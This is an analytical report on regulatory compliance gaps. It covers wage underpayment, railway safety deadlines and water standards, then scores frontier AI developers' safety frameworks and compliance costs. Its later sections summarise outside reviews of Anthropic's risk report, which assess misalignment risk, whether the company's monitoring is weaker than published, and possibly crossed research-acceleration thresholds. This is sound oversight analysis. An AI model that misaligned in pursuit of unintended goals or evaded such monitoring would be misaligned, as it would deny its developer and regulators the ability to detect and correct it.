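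Suppose an inspector sees through such titles half the time. The chance of a fine then falls from 30% to 15%, and the expected penalty from $300,000 to $150,000. The plant with nine trained staff still hires a real person, because that costs $100,000 and a sham post has an expected cost of $152,000. But the plant with eight, which would have spent $200,000 on two real posts, now creates two sham ones at an expected cost of $154,000. The two plants furthest behind also create sham posts. All five plants now have ten trained staff on record, but only two actually employ that many, one fewer than when faking was impossible.

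Raising the fine for false records from $1 million to $2 million would help. The plant with eight staff would go back to hiring, and the two worst plants would violate the rule openly. Norway takes this approach by treating deliberate misreporting by polluters as a serious crime, but Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* still found signs of evasive reporting there. In a small randomized experiment, auditors who visited Norwegian firms found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves.

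In Heyes's model, a regulator with a fixed budget may do better with fewer, more thorough inspections, because frequent inspections encourage firms to spend more on hiding violations, while thorough ones make hiding them less worthwhile. Heyes describes factories that set up "sanitized areas," clean but useless parts of a plant that make it harder for an inspector to find the dirty part. An inspector who checks one outlet at random is less likely to find the illegal one among twenty than among two.

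What inspectors check also matters. In Norway they mostly check routines, maintenance and internal audit systems and seldom measure emissions. A firm can break the rules on these while keeping its emissions within the limit. Inspectors have sensible reasons for this focus, since emissions vary from day to day and poor routines make accidents more likely. But *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* (Telle, 2004) found that a higher chance of inspection reduced violations, while its direct benefit to the environment was "more dubious."

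The state AI laws are exposed to this problem because many of the duties they impose are to write and publish documents. A developer could publish a detailed framework that its engineers rarely consult. To prevent that, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the threat of a fine also gives the developer a reason to promise as little as the law allows, in language too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

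## Evidence that larger gaps lead to more failures

Under the expected-penalty model, firms with costlier gaps should break a new rule more often. A proper test would measure each firm's gap before the rule takes effect and then record whether that firm complied. The nursing-home data could have allowed this test, but CMS repealed the staffing rule first. The best remaining evidence comes from minimum wages, railroads and drinking water, and none of it is complete.

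### Minimum wages

The gap created by a minimum wage increase is unusually easy to measure, although a minimum wage isn't a safety rule. If a state raises its minimum from $8 to $9 an hour, an employer who pays a worker $8.25 has a gap of 75 cents an hour, and closing it costs little more than that.

In *Understanding “Wage Theft”*, Clemens and Strain (2022) used a large government survey of American households to study what happened after states raised their minimum wages. They compared workers aged 16 to 25 in those states with workers in states that made no change, both before (2011 to 2013) and after (2016 to 2019) the increases. They counted a worker as underpaid if the reported wage was more than 25 cents below the state's minimum.

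The average young worker's pay rose by about 29 cents an hour for each dollar added to the minimum wage, while the average shortfall below the legal minimum rose by 3.6 cents, or about 12% of the gain. Among all workers aged 16 to 65, the increase in the shortfall was just under 17% of the gain. Most employers therefore complied, but raising the minimum increased violations. The estimates imply that a one-dollar increase nationwide would have raised wages by about $6.9 billion a year and underpayment by $1.2 billion.

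The study also separates states by how they raised their minimum wage. Nine states adjusted it every year for inflation under existing laws. The others passed new laws, which Clemens and Strain call small if they added less than $1 by January 2015 and large if they added $1 or more. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of young hourly workers who were underpaid, compared with states that made no change.

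| Type of increase | All states | Leaving out states with local minimum wages and workers who may be exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inflation adjustment | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| New law, small increase | +6.7 | +5.4 |
| New law, large increase | +6.6 | +7.2 |

Neither figure for inflation adjustment is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on size is mixed, since large increases led to about a third more underpayment than small ones in the last column but no more in the middle column. The difference between new laws and yearly adjustments is much larger and appears in both columns.

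The total size of the increases can't explain that contrast, because by 2019 the states that adjust their minimum wages for inflation had raised them by about as much as the states with small new increases. Clemens and Strain think advance notice explains it, since employers who know the minimum will rise every year can plan their hiring and benefits around it.

But yearly adjustments differ from new laws in other ways too. They come in small steps, so the gap an employer faces at any one time is smaller, even if the total over several years is the same. Employers in those states had also lived with the system for years. Some may have already adjusted when it began, perhaps by hiring fewer low-paid workers, and had little left to change. Notice alone also doesn't guarantee compliance. The new laws typically scheduled increases over several years, and underpayment kept rising as the later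 ones took effect, even though employers had known about them well in advance. Separating the effect of notice from the effect of size would require comparing similar employers, some facing large increases announced long in advance and others facing small ones announced at the last minute.

Some of the violations were probably delays rather than permanent refusals. Underpayment began to fall toward the end of the period after small increases, but only leveled off after large ones. In nine states that paused their increases for at least two years, underpayment began to fall around the fourth year.

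### How far to trust the wage results

The wages are self-reported, and people make mistakes. Clemens and Strain excluded workers whose wages the survey's statisticians had filled in, and focused on hourly workers who don't receive tips. They also point out that careless answers should be at least as common in states that adjust the minimum for inflation, where it tends to be harder to remember than $9 or $10. Yet reported underpayment didn't increase in those states. A study they cite found similar numbers of jobs below the minimum in this survey and in payroll-based records from three states. Mistakes probably inflate the estimate of total underpayment, but they are a poor explanation for the difference between types of increase.

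CLEAR, a US Labor Department service that grades research, reviewed the study in May 2026 in *Understanding “wage theft”*. It rated the causal evidence as low because the comparison didn't ensure that workers in the different groups of states were similar beforehand. The criticism is fair because states choose whether to raise their minimum wage, and those that did had stronger economies. Clemens and Strain partly answer it by showing that underpayment was not already rising faster in those states before the increases. Adding controls for age, education and the local economy hardly changes the result for small increases. In one sample, though, it reduces the result for large increases from 9.5 points to 6.6, which is another reason to be cautious about how much the size of the increase matters.

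Underpayment rose more in states with strong enforcement than in states with weak enforcement, the opposite of what the paper's model predicts. The preferred explanation is that enforcement depends on workers' complaints. A worker whose employer would rather cut the job than pay the new minimum has a reason to stay silent, and complaints have less room to fall in states where few workers complained to begin with. If this is right, the chance of getting caught falls as the gap grows, so the operators with the largest gaps may also be the hardest to detect.

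Research from other countries supports a link between the size of the gap and underpayment. Clemens and Strain cite two studies, one of ten European countries and one of eleven developing countries, which found that underpayment was most common where the minimum wage was high compared with average wages. The countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same states over time.

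These studies show that stricter standards bring more violations across a labor market. None of them measures an individual employer's gap and then follows that employer, so an inspector can't use them to decide which restaurant to visit.

### Positive train control

Unlike the wage studies, the evidence from American railroads includes an estimate of each operator's cost before the deadline. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. About a month later a new federal law required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials. The system uses radio links between trains, trackside equipment and control centers to stop a train automatically before it collides with another, takes a curve too fast or enters a work zone.

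Railroads had little commercial reason to want positive train control. In 2009 their safety regulator estimated that it would cost more than $10 billion in capital and $850 million a year in maintenance, compared with $90 million a year in safety benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The capital cost was close to what the whole industry invested in a typical year. The fine for willfully failing to equip a section of track was $25,000.

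Congress's audit office, the GAO, checked progress twice before the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) found that only one of the four largest freight railroads expected to finish on time. The industry had already spent $2.8 billion but had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives that needed the system. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), published less than four months before the deadline, drew on interviews with 29 railroads. Only five expected to be ready on their own tracks by the deadline, 20 expected to finish one to five years late, three had no completion date, and one had an exemption.

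In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met six conditions, such as having installed all their equipment and obtained the radio frequencies they needed. By the new deadline, only four of the 41 railroads had finished, according to the Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*. Nearly all the others used the extra time.

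Progress then slowed. No further railroad finished in 2019, and 24 of the 42 that GAO was tracking ended the year at the same stage they had reached in March. The regulator listed eight as at risk of missing the final deadline of December 31, 2020. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) notes that the regulator could not extend the deadline and that its head promised to recommend the maximum fine for any railroad that missed it. Some railroads made plans to suspend trains or run buses instead. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

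The largest freight railroads spent nearly $11.5 billion on positive train control (PTC), according to the Association of American Railroads' *America's Railroads Meet PTC Mandate, Look to the Future*. In 2013 the association had expected freight railroads to spend about $8 billion. Railway Age's *100% PTC* puts the industry's total above $15 billion, about 50% more than the regulator's 2009 estimate. That is a modest error for such a new technology, and even with the correct figure in 2009, the agency would not have known when the railroads would finish.

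Agencies also keep paying for the system after they install it. Among 17 commuter rail agencies that gave GAO complete estimates, the median share of operating costs spent on running it was about 4% in fiscal year 2022, and the highest was 12%.

Whether the railroads failed depends on the definition of failure. Congress extended the deadline before any railroad could miss it, so a count of violations would show almost perfect compliance, even though the rule took five years longer than planned. The delay also harmed safety. Federal accident investigators said in 2018 that they had examined 22 accidents since the law passed that the system could have prevented.

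### What the readiness reviews predicted

GAO's 2015 review lists each railroad's estimated cost and expected finishing date, so we can check whether the most expensive projects were the latest to finish. The table compares some of these estimates with what happened afterwards.

| Railroad | Estimated cost, 2015 | Cost per route mile | Expected finish, 2015 | Finished by end of 2018? | On the 2020 at-risk list? |
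|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrolink (Los Angeles) | $217 million | $1.0 million | Dec 2015 | Yes | No |
| Caltrain (San Francisco) | $231 million | $4.4 million | Dec 2015 | No | No |
| SEPTA (Philadelphia) | $328 million | $1.4 million | Dec 2015 | No | No |
| Union Pacific | $2.5 billion | $0.1 million | Dec 2018 | No | No |
| Metro-North (New York) | $524 million | $1.5 million | Dec 2018 | No | No |
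| New Mexico Rail Runner | $30–60 million | $0.3–0.6 million | Dec 2018 | No | Yes |
| Metra (Chicago) | $300–400 million | $0.7–0.9 million | 2019 | No | Yes |
| Norfolk Southern | $1.8 billion | $0.2 million | Dec 2020 | No | No |
| MBTA (Boston) | $490 million | $1.2 million | Dec 2020 | No | No |

Caltrain had by far the highest cost per mile and expected to be on time. Union Pacific had the largest bill of any railroad and expected to finish two years before Norfolk Southern, which had the smallest bill of the four big freight companies.

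Across the 12 commuter railroads that were adding the system to existing services, the rank correlation between total cost and expected finishing date is about 0.45. (A value of 1 would mean that costlier projects were always expected to finish later, and 0 would mean no relationship.) With so few railroads, that could easily be chance. The correlation between cost per mile and expected finishing date is about zero.

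Cost was even less useful for identifying the railroads that struggled at the end. If the regulator had decided in 2015 to watch the five commuter railroads with the highest costs, it would have chosen Metro-North, MBTA, Long Island Rail Road, Metra and SEPTA. Only two of the 12 railroads were on the at-risk list in 2020. The regulator would have been watching one of them, Metra, which is about as many as it could expect to catch by choosing five railroads at random.

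The choice of technology was more informative. All the large freight railroads were installing a system called I-ETMS, and the software for its central servers was running late. One of the 19 railroads in GAO's review that planned to use I-ETMS on at least part of their network expected to meet the 2015 deadline. Four of the eight that used only other systems expected to meet it, although two of those four shared a single project. That difference has little to do with what any one railroad was willing to spend.

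Of the 29 railroads, 22 named testing and getting the parts to work together as an obstacle, 21 named the regulator's capacity to review and approve their systems, and 16 named their dependence on another railroad's schedule. Only 11 named funding, and none of the four largest freight companies did.

Railroads could not solve many of these problems quickly by spending money. Two suppliers made the central servers, and one small railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. A commuter line with a single track could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour windows at night. The freight railroads had also put up about 10,000 radio poles without a required federal review. Even the regulator's officials had not foreseen this problem, and resolving it delayed the railroads by at least a year.

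Funding mattered for smaller operators. One small freight railroad expected to pay $32 million, as much as it normally spent on capital projects in ten years. Three of the four commuter railroads that expected to be on time had received state or federal money for the work. For these railroads, cost relative to budget was probably a better warning sign of delay than cost alone.

The reviews' main success was predicting that the industry as a whole would be late, and why. They were less reliable about individual railroads, mostly because the railroads' own forecasts were poor. In early 2013 a federal official said BNSF, Amtrak, Metrolink and the Alaska Railroad might be on schedule for 2015. Of these, only Metrolink had finished by the end of 2018, and Alaska was on the at-risk list in 2020. Kansas City Terminal was also on the list, although in 2015 it had expected to finish in 2016 or 2017.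 Norfolk Southern and MBTA, which had given themselves until December 2020, were not on the list.

This is partly because railroads in 2015 were forecasting when their own tracks would be ready, while full compliance also required every other railroad using those tracks to have a working system. SEPTA and Caltrain may therefore have been closer to their forecasts than they appear in the table. But even an honest operator can't give a reliable date for its own compliance when it depends on others.

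### Drinking water and machine guards

Railroads that struggled still finished within a few years of one another, but some water suppliers have trouble for much longer. *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) found that violations of health-based standards may have affected between 9 and 45 million Americans in each of 34 years. In 2015, nearly 21 million people relied on a water system that violated one of these standards.

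The count of people shows that violations can persist long after the cost of meeting a standard is well known. It is a poor measure of how many operators fail, however, because one city operator can serve as many people as a thousand village operators.

Cost per household is an obvious possible cause of these failures. In an invented example, removing arsenic costs a village of 200 households $100,000 a year and a city of 50,000 households $1 million. Each village household pays $500 a year and each city household $20, although the city's total bill is ten times as large. An inspector who ranked the two systems by total cost would wrongly put the city first.

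But the village is also less likely to employ anyone who knows how to run the filter. If it breaks the standard, the cause might be the $500 or the lack of a skilled operator. Both problems come from being small, so comparing small systems with large ones doesn't show which one caused the failure. It would be better to compare small systems that face the same cost per household but have different staff.

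Allaire's proposed remedies, as reported by UC Irvine, address both causes. They include financial support, technical guidance, and training to correct common failings in monitoring and maintenance. Allaire also suggests that small systems buy treated water from others or merge with them where feasible. A merger may be the best remedy because it both spreads the cost over more households and brings in trained staff, but for the same reason its success would not reveal which problem had caused the violations.

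Weil's 1996 study of machine-guarding rules, which require covers over blades and other moving parts, is a counterexample because it found high compliance despite weak enforcement. A guard is cheap compared with rebuilding a factory's ventilation, so the cost gaps may have been small. But almost any guard cost more than the tiny fine an employer could expect from OSHA in the early 1980s, so pressures other than fines must have mattered too.

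A later study by Weil, which Clemens and Strain cite, found that minimum-wage violations were common in industries where firms have trouble passing labor costs on to customers. This suggests that regulators should look at who pays for compliance as well as how much it costs. A monopoly supplier and a restaurant with many nearby competitors can face the same gap, but the restaurant may have more reason to break the rule because it can't raise prices as easily.

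### How much the gap predicts

Gap size seems to be a fair predictor of how much trouble an industry will have, but a poor predictor of which operators will have it. New laws that raised minimum wages increased underpayment, and the most expensive rail-safety rule in decades took five years longer than planned to implement. Within each case, though, the size of the gap mattered much less. Large new wage increases raised underpayment by at most about two points more than small ones, and the railroads' costs were only weakly related to when they finished.

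Time to prepare seems to matter more than the size of the gap, though the two are hard to separate. The wage study is the best evidence because it compares increases of similar total size that employers could anticipate to different degrees. The results differed by about seven points. The railroad case can't confirm this because every railroad faced the same original deadline. It shows only that seven years was too short for nearly all of them and twelve was enough.

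The effect of enforcement is the least certain. In the wage study, stronger enforcement was associated with larger increases in underpayment. Machine guards were common even with almost no enforcement. The railroads all finished once further extensions were impossible, which suggests that a firm final date matters more than the size of the fine. But several railroads had told GAO in 2015 that an extension would not change their plans, and the testing they still had to do would have taken years under any deadline.

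Judging by the railroads, capacity probably explains more of the differences between operators than cost does. Software, suppliers and dependence on others determined much of the railroads' schedule. This evidence comes mainly from interviews with railroads, and a late company has a reason to blame its suppliers. However, the delays in the I-ETMS software were real and affected both rich and poor railroads.

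No single study can separate all four influences. Clemens and Strain's data include comparison groups and variation in size, notice and enforcement, but no measure of an individual employer's gap or capacity. GAO reports costs and obstacles for individual railroads, but covers only one law, one deadline and one regulator. Water systems are the most promising source of evidence, because thousands of operators of different sizes have to meet the same standards.

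A regulator choosing where to send inspectors can best use a cost estimate to find operators whose compliance costs are large compared with their budgets. It should then ask what each operator still has to build or test, who supplies it, and whose approval the operator is waiting for. Measured progress is also more trustworthy than a promised date. The railroad regulator built its 2020 list this way, using the share of track in operation, the number of partner railroads already connected, unsolved technical problems, and the expected date of each safety plan.

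All eight railroads on that list met the deadline, but they were not necessarily false alarms. The regulator had given extra attention and trained inspectors to the regions where those railroads operated, and some of them might have been late without that help.

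## How far frontier developers' practice falls short of the new requirements

The railroad regulator could measure progress by counting miles of track with working equipment. A frontier developer's progress is harder to measure because much of what the new laws require is a written policy and evidence that the company follows it. Assessors therefore split each duty into checkable items, look for evidence on each one and score it.

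In this invented example, an assessor reads a developer's published policies to see how ready it is for New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents:

| Item | Weight | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can report an incident internally at any hour | 20% | Policy names a channel | 100% |
| A named person decides what counts as an incident | 30% | "Leadership may decide" | 25% |
| The report reaches the state within 72 hours | 40% | Policy promises reports "promptly" | 25% |
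| Staff rehearse the procedure | 10% | None | 0% |

The weighted score of 37.5% helps an assessor compare developers and find weak points, but New York wouldn't fine a company for its score. The law requires developers to report on time, and one with a vague policy but competent staff might never miss a deadline.

### Scores for the written frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies this way for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. The companies had promised to publish these policies at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. (Six others, including Mistral, made the same promise and had published nothing.)

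The study uses 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers its safeguards. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it would accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons.

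Each criterion gets a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider." Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 policies would score 54%.

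| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined | Gap between median and best practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% | 55 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% | 22 points |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** | **36 points** |

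SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and took them from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed serious risks for decades. The median of 18% therefore doesn't measure the share of its legal duties that a typical company meets.

Nine of the 12 policies don't commit the company to looking for kinds of risk it hasn't already identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

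### What the 54% figure shows

SaferAI calculated its 54% figure by taking the best score among 12 companies on each of 65 criteria. For example, if one developer scored 75% on auditing and 10% on whistleblower protection, and another scored the reverse, each would average 42.5%, but a company that copied the better policy in each area would score 75%.

This makes the figure useful evidence of what is feasible, because a company can't easily argue that nobody could commit to an annual outside audit when a competitor already has. The governance gap is probably the largest because most AI companies haven't adopted the methods for running risk committees and internal audits that banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.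 If so, a developer could close much of its governance gap by hiring and reorganizing, but closing its risk-analysis gap would depend on research that may not succeed.

But 54% probably overstates what is feasible. Scoring involves judgment, and taking the highest of 12 uncertain scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) also supplied the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict measures it may never have to carry out.

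SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and G42 earned the top score of 90% for both its risk committee and its commitment to outside audits. Without G42, the best score for a risk committee would fall to 25%, so the governance ceiling of 75% depends partly on G42's policy.

The figure measures what companies have promised, which is weaker evidence than what they have done. It still shows that the median company could have gone further.

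### Grades for 2026

SaferAI scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a more recent comparison, covering nine companies and using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. It notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from current harms to whistleblower protection, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the area grades.

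| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had published no safety framework. The other five had published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. The reviewers still criticized these documents for leaving authority unclear. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' approval.

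The institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. Several of its reviewers share that concern, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities, and a company with excellent safeguards could lose credit on two of them. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe, and the other records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

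Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. That fairly describes its business, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework.

The framework grades are more relevant to compliance than the overall grades. They mostly agree with SaferAI's scores, but this is limited corroboration because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The reviewers assigned their own grades, however, and rated Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of SaferAI's order. SaferAI had credited Meta for describing specific threats and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary."

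### Weaker promises

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Under its new policy, Anthropic would consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

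A simple checklist can miss this kind of change, because a policy can include conditions for a pause and still leave the decision entirely to the company. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine of 12 policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All four companies appear in both counts.

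SaferAI tracked changes in wording at two companies while it was doing its study:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Commits to notifying law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| xAI | Commits to having outside experts test its safeguards | May give outside testers unredacted publications |
| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | Threshold for speeding up AI research: "e.g. 2x" the rate from 2020 to 2024 | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
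| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee safety | "Appropriate governance function" |

The third row matters most for enforcement. If AI doubled the pace of research, an outsider with the right data could tell that it had met the old example of "2x," but nobody could tell with confidence from the same data whether it had met the new threshold.

The companies have a serious argument for flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Stelling and colleagues cite, points out that a fixed threshold can put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones continue developing. A pause by one developer might do little for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop under the same verifiable terms.

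When each company's standard depends on its competitors' standards, one company weakening its standard can give others a justification for weakening theirs. Anthropic's position would be easier to defend if it had specified what evidence about competitors would change its decision. To its credit, it published a long explanation for dropping its commitment, whereas SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Some changes may also have brought the documents closer to what companies were already doing, in which case their practice didn't get worse.

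### Good practice and the legal minimum

The scores from SaferAI and the institute measure how far companies are from good practice, not whether they comply with the law. California's SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, so a developer can come closer to compliance by committing to less in that framework.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and promises in its framework to have all of them safety-tested by outsiders, but has only seven tested. It could pay for three more tests, or it could change "all models" to "models where we judge it appropriate." The new wording would close the legal gap for future models at almost no cost, but the company would still have only seven tested. The change would lower its risk of a fine and also its score on SaferAI's criteria.

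| | Models tested | Promised tests missed | Likely effect on SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current framework | 7 | 3 | – |
| Pays for three more tests | 10 | 0 | None |
| Weakens the promise | 7 | 0 | Falls |

The second row shows that paying for the missing tests might not raise the score either, because SaferAI had already given credit for the promise.

California puts some limits on this strategy. A developer's framework must cover all ten topics in the law, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when it weakens its commitments. New York's stricter wording should make vague frameworks riskier there, although no court has decided how much detail is enough.

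A developer's SaferAI score may be a poor guide to its legal risk, because a company with a long, specific framework has more promises to break than one with a short, vague framework. An inspector who used the scores to decide where to look first might start with xAI, which scored 16%, and find little in its policy that was definite enough to enforce. Anthropic, which scored 34%, has made many more commitments that an inspector could check.

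In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in addition to its main safety policy. SaferAI scored the main policy because it was more comprehensive. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, cited in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally.

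One argument for keeping two documents is that a company may be more willing to set itself ambitious goals if a state can't fine it for missing them. But the public then needs to know which promises are enforceable, and can learn little about that from a high score for the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy has also become less firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the February 2026 version as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

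### What the Code of Practice adds

Promising less is a weaker strategy under the EU's Code of Practice, because signatories must give the European AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. A signatory that deleted its plans for outside evaluation could fall short of the Code even if it followed the rest of its framework perfectly.

This brings the European legal standard closer to what SaferAI measures. Stelling and colleagues say their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions but leave a full comparison to later work. The Future of Life Institute matched its indicators to the Code and to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but told its reviewers to treat the legal provisions as background. Neither set of scores therefore measures a company's compliance.

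Some of SaferAI's individual criteria do bear on particular requirements. The table pairs them approximately, using the scores for the five leading developers:

| SaferAI criterion | Related requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of risks | State transparency reports | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| External audit | Illinois audit from 2028 | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
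| Outside vetting of how safeguards are monitored | Outside evaluators under the Code | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | White House Accord (voluntary) | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

The companies generally came closer to meeting the requirements for disclosure than those for outside checks. This is roughly consistent with the expected-penalty model, since publishing a document costs less than letting an outsider test the company's work. Most of these companies scored lowest on outside vetting and having a board committee, neither of which is required by any American state law.

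A low score in this table doesn't show that a company will miss a deadline. Google, Meta and xAI promised almost no outside auditing in their earlier policies, but have since agreed to it under the White House Accord. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, but its policy offered outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures and explicitly excluded whether those procedures worked.

### When outsiders see more than the public

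A company's written policy may leave out good safeguards or describe safeguards that don't work. Telling these cases apart requires access to the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some material redacted, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. METR's staff received the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to strong safeguards or alignment training.

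They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have underestimated the gap at the company that scored highest in both comparisons.

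This is a single, fairly limited review of one developer. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and didn't inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions. SaferAI had given all 12 companies a score of 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

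METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up research dangerously. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether that affected the findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that Anthropic's report had understated how much its research was accelerating.

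A regulator would struggle to settle that disagreement. Anthropic defines the threshold and holds most of the evidence about whether its models have crossed it. It had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report. The revision may have been an improvement, but a developer that can redefine its own warning signs needs an outside reviewer with access to the underlying data.

The reviews don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. Anthropic let outsiders examine its reasoning and publish their criticism, and a company that refuses such reviews will have fewer known faults. Inspectors should be careful not to punish that openness by assuming that companies without critical reviews are safer.

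Companies still keep private much of the information a regulator would need to measure the remaining gap. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it can't independently verify most of what they do report. Outside testers may depend on the developer for payment and may get access to a model late. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." Anyone reading the results at release would have learned little about the risk during that period.

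## What closing the gap would cost a frontier developer

An assessor who scores a company's safety policy and finds that it lacks outside testing still has to work out how many people, how much computing and how many weeks the testing would take before putting a price on it. Published estimates of what AI rules cost mostly cover staff time, much of it spent on documents. The estimates also start from different baselines, so readers need to check what each one counted before comparing totals.

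### The Future Society's 2023 estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) offers the estimate closest to a frontier developer's situation. The nonprofit published the memo while the EU was still negotiating the text of the AI Act. It estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, because those were the strictest under discussion.

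The Future Society counted only the work that Article 28b would add to what leading companies already did, which included paying people to attack their models in search of faults (red-teaming).

| Added cost per model | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
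| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total** | **€0.82 million** | **€0.98 million** | **€1.41 million** |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The internal evaluation needs five people for three months. Two are researchers paid about €425,000 a year each and three are operations or legal staff paid €200,000 each, so three months of their pay comes to about €362,500. The Future Society lengthened its time estimate by a third for every tenfold increase in training compute, which gives five and a third months at 10²⁶ operations.

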